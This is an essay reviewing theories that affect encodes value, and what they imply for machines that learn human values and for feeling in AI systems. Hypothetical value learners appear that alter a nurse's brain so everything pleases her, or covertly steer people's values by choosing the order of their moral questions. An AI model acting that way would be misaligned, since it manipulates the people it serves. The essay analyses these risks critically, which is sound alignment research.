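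The hypothesis therefore includes the most important part of the identification thesis, the claim that affect causes choice. But Shenhav lists how people learn these feelings as an open question, so he could be right even if the feelings didn't summarize past reward. He also leaves open what determines which outcomes come to mind. A person's choices may depend on this as much as on how the outcomes feel, as with Hamza and his windows.

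### Four other roles for feeling

Shenhav sorts earlier theories by the role they give to feeling:

| Role of feeling | Example |
|---|---|
| By-product of value | Happiness reflects recent prediction errors but doesn't drive choices |
| Source of value | Enjoying a meal creates a stored value, which later guides the choice of restaurant |
| Input to value | Someone considers how a risk makes them feel, or a passing mood affects the decision |
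| Separate driver of action | A craving for unhealthy food competes with a calm judgement that other food is better |

Byrnes's account of pleasure fits the second row, and Crockett's Pavlovian system fits the last. All four roles allow for another form of value that guides action without being felt. Shenhav objects that nobody has explained how the brain would calculate this unfelt value or weigh it against feelings. If the brain instead derives this value from feelings, it must somehow convert feelings about meals, films and partners into one abstract quantity, and keep that quantity accurate as circumstances change. He thinks it is simpler to suppose that feelings are the only form of value.

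These are real gaps in the rival theories, but they don't show that a second value system is impossible. Shenhav himself holds that when feelings conflict, as when someone wants dessert but fears other people's judgement, the stronger and more vivid feeling wins. An unfelt value could compete with a feeling in the same way, as the three systems in Crockett's account do when they "vote".

Shenhav suggests that researchers added a second system partly because they thought of feelings as occasional, intense and involuntary. He uses "affect" more broadly, to include mild pleasure about lunch, brief dread at having left one's coffee at home, and feelings that deliberate thought evokes. Without this broad definition, the hypothesis would be plainly false, because people make many decisions without feeling anything intense.

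People also differ in which feelings they want. Some seek excitement and others calm, so one person goes skiing and another goes hiking. Shenhav suggests that this may reflect which outcomes come to mind and how those outcomes feel to each person. But he also considers a separate setting that determines which feelings attract a person. If there is such a setting, it is part of what the person values but is not itself a feeling.

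### Predictions and early evidence

If the brain has only one value system, the same outcome could produce overlapping brain activity whether a cue brings it to mind or the person thinks of it deliberately. Theories with separate automatic and deliberate systems usually predict different activity in the two cases. Shenhav also predicts that measures of affect will forecast choices better than the objective size of a reward does, but many rival theories predict this too.

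A more distinctive prediction concerns regret. Suppose someone chooses sushi worth 8 to them over tacos worth 7, and someone else chooses a sandwich worth 3 over soup worth 2. Each chosen meal is worth 1 more than the alternative, so economic theory treats the two choices as equally easy to regret. If people instead respond to each outcome separately, giving up something worth 7 could bother them more than giving up something worth 2.

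Hadi reports an unpublished study in which one of Shenhav's students asked people to list their goals for the coming day. For each goal, people also said what would happen if they did or didn't complete it, and how good or bad that would be. Both the good consequences of completing a goal and the bad consequences of not completing it helped predict which goals people pursued, but the bad consequences were the better predictor. This result fits the grant example, in which fear of missing the deadline matters most. But people may feel worse about abandoning a goal because they have already committed to it.

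Teoh, Reisman, Heffner and colleagues (2026) found that people's feelings during a learning task predicted their choices and their beliefs about future outcomes, beyond what the rewards predicted. Models in which feelings influenced learning fitted the data better than models with reward alone. This is good evidence that affect matters, but the feelings changed what people expected to receive, which also fits theories in which feeling is a source of value or an input to it. If Shenhav's stronger claim is right, a model with affect alone should do as well as one that also includes reward. The results of Parr and colleagues count against that.

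Brain imaging has the same limitation. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* calls its results consistent with theories like Shenhav's, because the circuits that predicted people's behaviour also predicted their affective responses. If affect were only a by-product of value, the same circuits could still predict behaviour and affect.

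### Do goals come before feelings?

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, hold instead that people mentally represent a goal and become attached to it once they have chosen it. They describe an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who learned them afterwards tended to keep their goal, although they had not yet invested anything in it.

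Holton and colleagues suggest that chosen goals can generate their own rewards. A child may work hard to stack blocks to a certain height, get upset if they fall too soon, and then happily knock the tower down once it is finished. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick made a similar point about sport. People may start a game to see friends or get exercise, but once it is under way they want to win.

Shenhav can explain why players keep playing, since giving up would now feel bad. Hadi says his lab calls such unpleasant possibilities "affective cliffs", and that they keep people pursuing a goal even if people rarely think about them. But giving up feels bad partly because the player has adopted the goal of winning, so this feeling can't explain why the player adopted that goal. Shenhav could say that people adopt the goal because they expect it to make the game more fun. That is plausible for football,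 but it is harder to say what expected feeling leads a child to choose one height for a tower over another.

*A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (2026) builds the goal-first view into simulated agents, whose affect depends on how far they are from a goal and whether they have a way to reach it. In a dice game, affect rose when the agent moved from a state in which it could do nothing to one in which it could throw. In one version, a near miss also produced better affect than a throw far from the target, while in another, affect stayed at a negative baseline unless the agent hit the target exactly. Evidence that people feel better as they approach success would therefore fit both theories. To distinguish them, an experiment would have to give people an arbitrary goal and test whether their feelings about its outcome change before or after they adopt it.

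### Is valence a judgement or a command?

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) agrees with Shenhav that affect is central to choice. When people choose intuitively, they imagine the options, respond to each with positive or negative valence, and usually pick the one with the highest overall valence. Many researchers therefore call valence the "common currency" of such decisions. Carruthers thinks "common scale" may be better, because largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, even though people can weigh one against the other.

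Philosophers disagree about what valence is. Luca Barlassina and M. Hayward argue that it is a command about the experience it belongs to, so pleasure amounts to "more of this!" and displeasure to "less of this!" Carruthers argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for the organism's survival and reproduction. This representation doesn't involve the concepts of good and bad, much as we can see that one crowd is larger than another without counting.

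The identification thesis needs something like Carruthers's view, because a value function is an estimate and can be wrong. If valence were a command, it could be unwise but not inaccurate. If valence represents value, an artificial sweetener that tastes as good as sugar gives a false impression of its worth. The dispute also bears on what people ultimately want. If valence is a command about experience and underlies every decision, people do everything to have or avoid certain experiences. That doesn't follow if valence represents the value of things in the world.

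Carruthers's main argument is based on how valence guides choices. Someone who vomits after eating chicken salad may be unable to bear the thought of chicken for weeks. This disgust carries the information that chicken may be harmful, which is why the disgust is a useful guide to choices. On several leading theories of mental representation, a signal represents what it carries information about if that information explains the signal's role. Valence must therefore represent value, whatever else it does.

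Carruthers then argues that we need not suppose the signal also gives commands. When an apple tastes better than expected, the brain raises its stored value for eating apples. Explaining this requires an expected value and an experienced one, but no command to prolong the experience. He accepts that a signal could both represent and command, but says that those who believe in the command must show what it adds.

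His other arguments are less decisive. He argues that if valence were a command, it would appear in brain areas that plan actions or maintain goals, but researchers find it mainly elsewhere, including the orbitofrontal cortex. However, the brain could produce a command in one place and carry it out in another. He also points out that people stare at gruesome accidents, although the command "less of this!" should make them look away. That is a good counterexample to a simple version of the theory, but curiosity could produce a stronger command to keep looking.

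In the apple example, valence is distinct from the stored value. The brain's appraisal system stores a value for eating apples and produces valence when the person imagines or eats one. For Carruthers, affect is a readout of the stored value, and intuitive decisions depend on that readout. His account therefore differs from both the strongest version of the identification thesis, in which affect is the store, and the fuel-gauge version, in which affect has no direct effect on choice. If someone changed the valence the walker feels about the street without changing the stored value, the walker would probably change route, at least until the brain used the stored value to produce the old feeling again.

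### Goals without anticipated pleasure

Carruthers also describes decisions that bypass valence. In *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished paper, he says he often takes a break from writing to play a few games of solitaire. After deciding that a game will be his last, he finds himself starting another. He still seems to want to win, even though he is bored, doesn't expect to enjoy the next game or even winning it, and doesn't dread going back to work.

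His more serious example is an addict who feels a powerful urge to take a drug but no longer expects to enjoy it. Habit can't fully explain this, because the addict may make elaborate plans and will take the drug in an unfamiliar way if necessary. The addict wants a result and will pursue it by any available means, whereas the impulse to run from a bear prompts a particular kind of action.

Carruthers concludes that "wanting" without "liking" is a goal, and that people can form goals in two ways. They can imagine an outcome and respond to it with pleasure. Or a cue, such as the sight of a syringe for an addict, can combine with a value stored from past rewards and create the goal without any pleasant anticipation. The addict's goal is intrinsic because the addict doesn't pursue the drug as a means to something else.

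Carruthers supports the direct route with an experiment on rats that had learned to pull a chain for food. Researchers then gave them a drug that would make the food disgusting. The rats kept pulling hard until they had tasted the food again. He argues that if they had been imagining the food, they would have felt disgust immediately, as people do at the thought of something that recently made them ill.

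That inference is doubtful. The thought of the food could still have evoked the old pleasant feeling, because the rats had not yet experienced the food as disgusting. A learner that stored values as affect would behave the same way. To show that the rats acted without pleasant anticipation, researchers would need to measure "liking" reactions before the rats pulled the chain. The salt-deprived rats did show a little "liking" to a cue alone.

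Carruthers also cites a 2007 experiment by Lau and Passingham. Participants judged either whether a word was abstract or whether it had two syllables, depending on whether they saw a square or a diamond. Just before showing this cue, the researchers showed a square or diamond that participants could not consciously see. When the hidden shape was the cue for the other task, people were slower and made more mistakes, as if it had activated that task. They seem unlikely to have begun looking forward to it. But they had already agreed to do both tasks, so the hidden shape probably activated an existing instruction rather than creating something they wanted for its own sake.

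The addict is the strongest case. Shenhav would say that an addict may act to escape the bad feeling of an unsatisfied craving, even without expecting pleasure. Carruthers allows that relief from the urge may be the only benefit the addict expects, but argues that the bad feeling arises because a goal the addict already has is frustrated, so it can't have created the goal. This seems right if the urge comes before the distress. The amphetamine experiment, in which rats worked harder for sugar without "liking" it more, also supports a direct route from cue to goal, though it didn't measure whether the drug made waiting for sugar more unpleasant.

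If this route exists, not all values are stored affect, and Shenhav's hypothesis is false. Sotala's claim that affect "at least partially" encodes value could still be true. The link with reinforcement learning would also hold, because the addict's goal still depends on a value learned from past reward. The brain would have one or more stores of learned value, and some learned values would influence choice through feeling and others without it.

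### Can a value be too faint to feel?

Shenhav could also answer the solitaire example by suggesting that losing a game leaves a slight dissatisfaction, which starting another relieves, but that the feeling is too faint for Carruthers to notice. Shenhav's definition of affect allows for feelings this small. But Hadi reports him as saying that people can't be wrong about how something currently feels to them. If that's true, Carruthers's report that he felt no attraction to the next game should count as strong evidence against the hypothesis. Shenhav can argue that Carruthers overlooked a feeling only if he gives up this claim.

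Some unnoticed feelings can reasonably be counted as affect. Someone absorbed in a conversation may not notice a sore back until a friend asks about it, and then realize that it has been bothering them for an hour. The feeling was available to them even though they weren't attending to it.

Carruthers goes further and argues that valence can be entirely unconscious. In his example, a person proofreading an article reads the word "island". This activates memories of a Caribbean holiday, at first unconsciously, and their positive valence attracts attention until the person starts to daydream. Unconscious valence could therefore help explain which outcomes come to mind, the question Shenhav leaves open. When the gut detects sugar or fat, it sends signals to the brain, and Carruthers also counts these signals as unconscious pleasure in *Pleasure and Desire*, a blog post about a 2025 book.

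These gut signals have a role in learning and may well represent value. But if any signal with this role counts as affect, the claim that affect drives all choices means little more than that value drives them. Unfelt values would then support the hypothesis instead of counting against it. The identification thesis would also lose its point, which is that the brain encodes value in something people feel. And it would be harder to learn someone's values by asking about their feelings.

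To keep the hypothesis testable, Shenhav needs a way to detect faint affect that doesn't rely on the choice he wants to explain. He recommends combining people's reports with bodily measurements and brain imaging, and measuring their feelings about things unrelated to the task. *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect that require introspection* suggests that reporting feelings may change what people learn about them, so reports alone won't be enough.

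Researchers could use strong feelings to identify a pattern of brain activity, then look for a weaker version of it during dull decisions. Because similar brain regions respond to feeling and expected reward, they would have to make sure the pattern reflected feeling rather than expected reward. They could use situations in which the two differ, as in the third study by Parr and colleagues, where an irrelevant sum of money changed how people felt about a symbol's result but not what the symbol was worth. If people then made consistent choices without the pattern, that would count against the hypothesis.

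The strength of a feeling provides another test. In Shenhav's account, stronger and more vivid feelings have more influence, so a faint feeling can decide between options only when nothing stronger opposes it. A faint feeling might be enough to make Carruthers play another game of solitaire when he has no strong feelings about returning to work, but it can't explain why an addict takes a drug despite vividly dreading the consequences. For the hypothesis to hold, the addict must also have a strong opposing feeling, such as distress at going without the drug, and researchers should be able to detect it before the addict acts.

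## Should a machine learn human values from concept affect?

Sotala proposed the identification thesis so that a value learner would know what to look for in a human mind. In Sotala's sketch, the machine would first find out what a particular person finds rewarding, such as food and certain emotions, and perhaps the competence, autonomy and close relationships that some psychologists consider universal needs. It would then map the person's concepts, record the affect each one carries, and use this to rank possible outcomes. When unsure about an outcome, it would simulate how much reward the person would get from living in those circumstances, to predict how they would come to value them. It would also judge its own actions by the person's values and avoid any that conflicted with them.

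The machine's check on its own actions addresses the old worry that, for a machine that satisfies preferences, changing the person may be easier than changing the world. *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?* (Creighton, 2019) describes an AI that learns that people want to be happy and so stimulates their brains to produce constant joy. Sotala comments in the article that people would feel this wasn't what they had meant.

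### A plan to make everything pleasant

Suppose a value learner works for a nurse called Ruth and considers altering her brain so that everything she experiences pleases her. Sotala gives no formula for combining the affect of several concepts, so this table uses invented numbers and adds them.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find sources of reward | Food, company, her patients' recovery |
| Map concepts to affect | Being happy +8, worrying about patients who need her +6, someone altering her mind −9 |
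| Rank the plan | 8 − 6 − 9 = −7, against 0 for leaving her alone |
| Simulate her new life | +10 at every moment, so she would come to value it highly |
| Check the machine's action | Her present values reject it, so the machine must not do it |

The plan loses 6 points because the altered Ruth would feel no concern for her patients, and Ruth values that concern even though the worry is unpleasant.

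The ranking and the simulation disagree because they use different brains. Simulation is a reasonable way to predict whether Ruth would like living in another city, since moving wouldn't change what her brain finds rewarding. But when a plan would change that, a simulation shows only that the plan would work.

The check gives the right answer here, but it relies on the same map as the ranking, so it isn't an independent safeguard. If the machine misread Ruth's −9 as −1, the plan would score +1 and pass both the ranking and the check.

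The plan could also pass after a series of small changes. Suppose Ruth's dread of having her mind altered bothers her, and she accepts a treatment that reduces it by a third. The −9 becomes −6, and three more such treatments bring it to about −1.8. The plan now scores 8 − 6 − 1.8 = 0.2. Ruth approved every treatment, but she would have rejected the result at the start. The machine could prevent this by judging the whole series by her original values. But if it always did this, it would hold her to values she had outgrown, a danger that Sotala calls "value lock-in".

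### Reading feelings from outside

This design depends on an accurate map, and none of the methods psychologists use would produce one. Ratings can record opinions instead of feelings, implicit tests predict behaviour poorly, and brain regions that respond to feeling also respond to expected reward. Byrnes argues that what people say they value depends on how they want to appear, so asking them would also give biased answers. A machine could combine these methods, but any errors they share would remain.

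The map would also need to change with the person's state. With 1,000 concepts and 20 yes-or-no facts about that state, such as whether the person is hungry or tired, a table covering every combination would need about a billion entries. The machine would therefore need a model of how Ruth's brain produces affect, which would be much harder to build than a list of what she likes.

Even with a perfect model, the machine would have to choose which state to consult. Sotala cites, as evidence that affect adjusts to context, that someone alone outdoors at night may suddenly find a familiar, comfortable route aversive. Suppose Ruth asks the machine at noon to plan her walk home. It could use how she feels about the route now or how she will feel at midnight, and her feelings about the route can't determine which should count. Her fear is better information if the night really is more dangerous,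 but otherwise the machine may serve her better by following her daytime view.

### Choosing the order of the questions

People's values also conflict, so a map may not give one consistent ranking. Sotala suggests that the machine could use Haidt's account of private reasoning to predict how a person would resolve a conflict. In Haidt's example, abortion may feel wrong to someone while they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. They consider each side in turn, build a case for it, and stop when one side feels right.

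Sotala notes that the result could depend on the order in which a person considers their dilemmas, because an intuition may weaken when it loses a conflict. Suppose someone's intuitions about honesty, loyalty and fairness have strengths of 6, 5 and 4, and each loss halves an intuition's strength. They have to decide whether to report a friend's fraud, which sets honesty against loyalty, and whether to give another friend a job that a stranger deserves, which sets loyalty against fairness.

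| Order | Fraud | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud first | Honesty wins, 6 to 5, and loyalty falls to 2.5 | Fairness wins, 4 to 2.5, so the stranger gets it |
| Job first | Honesty wins, 6 to 5 | Loyalty wins, 5 to 4, so the friend gets it |

Neither order is obviously correct. Sotala treats this as useful flexibility. If a person's values could settle in several ways, the machine might nudge the person towards the set that is easiest to satisfy, provided the person approves of this given their present values. Someone who prizes independence, or who wants to find an objective morality, might refuse. Several machines could also coordinate to guide the world's population towards values that as many people as possible could share.

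This permission gives the machine a lot of power. In the example, it could decide who gets the job just by raising that question first, and the person would experience the outcome as their own considered judgement. The aim of making values easy to satisfy also favours changes that make people want less. A man who hopes to reconcile with his brother is harder to satisfy than one who has stopped caring, but few people would think a machine had helped him by making him stop caring.

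Sotala's condition offers less protection than it seems to. Most people have never thought about an AI system choosing the order of their moral questions, so they may have no affect about it for the machine to consult. A stricter rule would allow only nudges that the person had understood and approved, rather than any that their values didn't oppose. The machine would also need to present the nudge fairly, because "helping you think things through" and "steering you towards values that are easier to satisfy" could describe the same action but evoke opposite feelings.

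### Could a person's feelings be wrong about their values?

Even if the machine reads Ruth's affect perfectly and the identification thesis is true, it might not follow that her affect shows what she values.

Suppose that, for an addict, taking a drug has an affect of +9 and being a drug user has an affect of −6. The sum favours the drug, but the addict may sincerely say that the craving isn't part of what they value. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt analysed such cases as conflicts between a desire and a desire about that desire. Sotala's map contains both sides of the conflict, but it doesn't explain why the −6 should outrank the +9, since feelings about one's feelings are still feelings. Gary Watson raised the same objection to Frankfurt in 1975, asking why a desire should gain special authority merely by being about another desire.

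Ingrained disgust creates the reverse problem, in which the feeling to be overruled is negative. Imagine a man whose family taught him that a neighbouring community was unclean. He now thinks this is false and cruel, but he still feels disgust at the thought of eating in their homes. Conditioned feelings can persist like this, as they did in Sherman's experiment with Chinese characters. A machine that followed the man's map would steer him away from his neighbours, but he would rather it helped him get over his disgust.

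A natural answer is that people value whatever they would endorse after careful reflection with accurate information. On this view, the man values his neighbours' company, because his disgust depends on a belief he has rejected. Sotala's design can include reflection, though the reflection still ends when one side feels right. The outcome would then still depend on affect, but on the affect that remains after reflection rather than the immediate reaction that a survey or scan would record.

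But reflection isn't always more reliable than feeling. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and feels guilty when he doesn't. His sympathy for Jim is a better guide than the principle he endorses. A machine that always favoured endorsed principles would conclude that he should turn Jim in. Further reflection might have changed Huck's mind, but the machine would then have to predict the result of reflection that never took place, and that result could depend on the order of the questions.

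### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes in their brain would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects most people to refuse to connect to the machine for life, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of doing and being so.

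The identification thesis can accommodate this refusal, which seems to refute any theory on which people value only pleasant experiences. People decide by how the idea of the machine feels now, and the idea of a life of illusion can feel bad even if living it would feel wonderful. Likewise, a plan that would have pleased Ruth at every moment had a negative score on her map.

That bad feeling about the experience machine is hard to explain as an estimate of future reward. A reward of *r* at every step has a total discounted value of r/(1 − γ). Suppose ordinary life brings a reward of 1 per step and the machine would bring 3. With γ = 0.9, ordinary life is worth 10 and the machine 30. If affect is an estimate of future reward, someone who feels that the machine is worth less than 10 has made an error, and a helpful value learner should correct it. But most people who refuse the machine don't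 think they have miscalculated how pleasant it would be.

In standard reinforcement learning, reward both teaches the learner and is what the learner tries to maximize. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a solution that separates these two roles. It argues that in people a reward signal only teaches, by providing evidence about a hidden quantity called basic value, which is what the mind tries to increase. De Font-Reaulx compares this to vision, where signals from the retina help someone judge an object's distance, but the judgement is about the object, not the retina.

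Artificially produced reward is then misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and people can discount it once they know its source. De Font-Reaulx illustrates this kind of correction with a person who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. Temporal-difference learning can still find the right values if the reward signal is correct on average, but it fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for instance if basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

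The same reasoning applies to the earlier cases. The addict's drug produces a strong signal without the good that such signals normally indicate, and the man's disgust comes from false things his family told him. In both cases, the brain could store its value estimates as concept affect, and those estimates could still be wrong about what the person values. A machine should therefore treat affect as evidence of what people value, and help them correct it when it is based on bad information.

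Under this proposal, the machine has the hard task of discovering what basic value is for each person. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation and doesn't require anything in the world to correspond to it. In one example, a man called Kurt tries to maximize holiness, and this explains his behaviour even if holiness doesn't exist. If it doesn't, a value learner could not give it to him. It could give him the feeling of holiness, which the theory was meant to rule out, or tell him that his life's aim is empty, which he might not want to hear. The theory explains well why Kurt would reject the feeling, but not what the machine should do for him.

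### Worley's argument from valence

In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, the AI safety writer Gordon Worley argues that human values are rooted in valence, so anyone who wants to build an AI that shares them must understand how values arise from valence. Worley relies on evidence, collected by Carruthers in 2018, that a single brain system handles both positive and negative valence. For example, the painkiller Tylenol dulls pleasure as well as physical pain and grief.

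Carruthers concludes that valence represents how good or bad things are. Worley objects that this explains something simple, valence, by something more complicated, value, and proposes the reverse. The brain consists of many control systems that work rather like thermostats, and each produces valence to signal whether things are moving towards its target. What people experience as values is the brain's combination of these signals. In simplified notation:

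P(x) = A(v₁(x), v₂(x), …)

Here *x* is a state of the world as the person perceives it, v₁, v₂ and so on are the valence signals that state produces, and A combines them into one number. The person prefers whichever state has the higher P, and Worley defines an aligned AI by comparing its ranking of states with the person's. Valence is in principle observable, so researchers could replace some assumptions about what behaviour reveals with findings from neuroscience. Worley presents the model as a bet that those findings are correct, and admits that no brain could rank every possible state.

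Because P depends on the world as the person perceives it, a perfect illusion gets the same score as the real thing. Nozick's machine would therefore count as a complete success. Sotala's map avoids this result because it can include how the person feels about living in an illusion.

One reader made a similar objection with an imaginary drug, "super-heroin". People who grew up on it would probably want nothing else, but people who didn't would refuse it, and their refusal is a genuine preference. The reader argued that valence trains people's preferences, but those preferences don't aim at valence, so we would still have to study behaviour to find out what they are. Worley replied that a detailed model of the brain would at least require weaker assumptions than watching behaviour from outside. That seems right, but Worley thereby concedes that the AI has to learn the preferences as well as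 the signal that trained them.

Worley (2020) continued the project in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, and a reader objected to its use of the word "values". The reader accepted that the brain plausibly uses valence as a single scale for most decisions, but denied that valence is therefore what we mean by human values. On this view, the word refers to things like preferences, tastes and intentions, which belong to a higher level of description. A family may compare rent and piano lessons in pounds, but that doesn't mean it values pounds. *Human Values ≠ Goodness* similarly objects to defining goodness as human values, since a definition can't change what a common word means.

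Worley answered that neuroscience is necessary but not sufficient, and that both levels matter. The objection is stronger against Worley's view than against Sotala's, because Sotala says that values are the concepts and that affect records how good or bad they are. We can still learn something from the family's budget about how much it cares about music. But the budget would be a poor guide if the family had signed up for the lessons by mistake or felt trapped by the contract, and affect can mislead a value learner in similar ways.

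### Does an artificial value network have feelings?

Sutskever compared emotion to a value function, but even if feelings encode a value function in people, a machine's value function may not be a feeling. In his May 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin sets out conditions for a state to count as a pleasant or unpleasant experience. The state must be about something current or imagined, such as an action or a situation, and it must motivate a response that treats that thing as good or bad, such as continuing it, avoiding it or learning to seek it. Butlin adds more tentatively that the state should feed into further thinking instead of causing an action directly. It must also be conscious, and Butlin leaves open whether any AI system is conscious.

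These conditions separate systems that all use reinforcement learning:

| Part of the system | Butlin's assessment |
|---|---|
| Reward signal in simple model-free training | Not an experience of the input, because it arrives after the network has processed the input and only changes the network's weights |
| AlphaGo's value network, which rates possible future positions in the board game Go | A candidate, because its ratings influence which moves the program considers and chooses |
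| The deep Q-network's action values | More like feelings of motivation, because they are the final result of evaluation |

If Butlin is right, the outputs of the deep Q-network that plays Atari games resemble Byrnes's motivational valence more than felt pleasantness. But AlphaGo's ratings resemble a person's reaction to an imagined outcome, and AlphaGo produces them without receiving any reward at the time.

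Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, makes the much stronger claim that the evaluation at the core of learning is itself felt, and that training today's AI systems therefore already produces experience on a large scale. Butlin's first case is a reason to doubt this. If a reward only adjusts the weights after the network has processed an input, it can't affect that processing, so it is hard to see when the feeling would occur.

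Researchers have begun to look for a connection between reward and representations of emotion in language models. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026), Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov rewarded models for reaching some emotionally neutral symbols in a maze and punished them for reaching others. The internal pattern for punished routes resembled the models' representations of negative emotions. When the researchers added this pattern to a model's activity during unrelated tasks, the model described its state more negatively, expressed more self-doubt and refused more requests. The pattern had the same effects in models that had never trained on the maze, so training on the maze seems to have drawn on an existing representation. The researchers don't claim that the models feel anything.

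That experiment compared reward with punishment, so it doesn't establish that the pattern rises and falls with the amount of reward a model expects. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) come closer to measuring expectation. They found a pattern in a small language model, Qwen3-8B, that tracked how likely the model's current approach was to succeed. Strengthening the pattern made the model persist with a solution, and weakening it made the model go back and try something else. But strengthening the pattern on one option in a list didn't make the model choose that option more often. They interpret the pattern as the model's confidence in its own course of action, not as a measure of how desirable something is, and they didn't test whether the pattern resembles an emotion.
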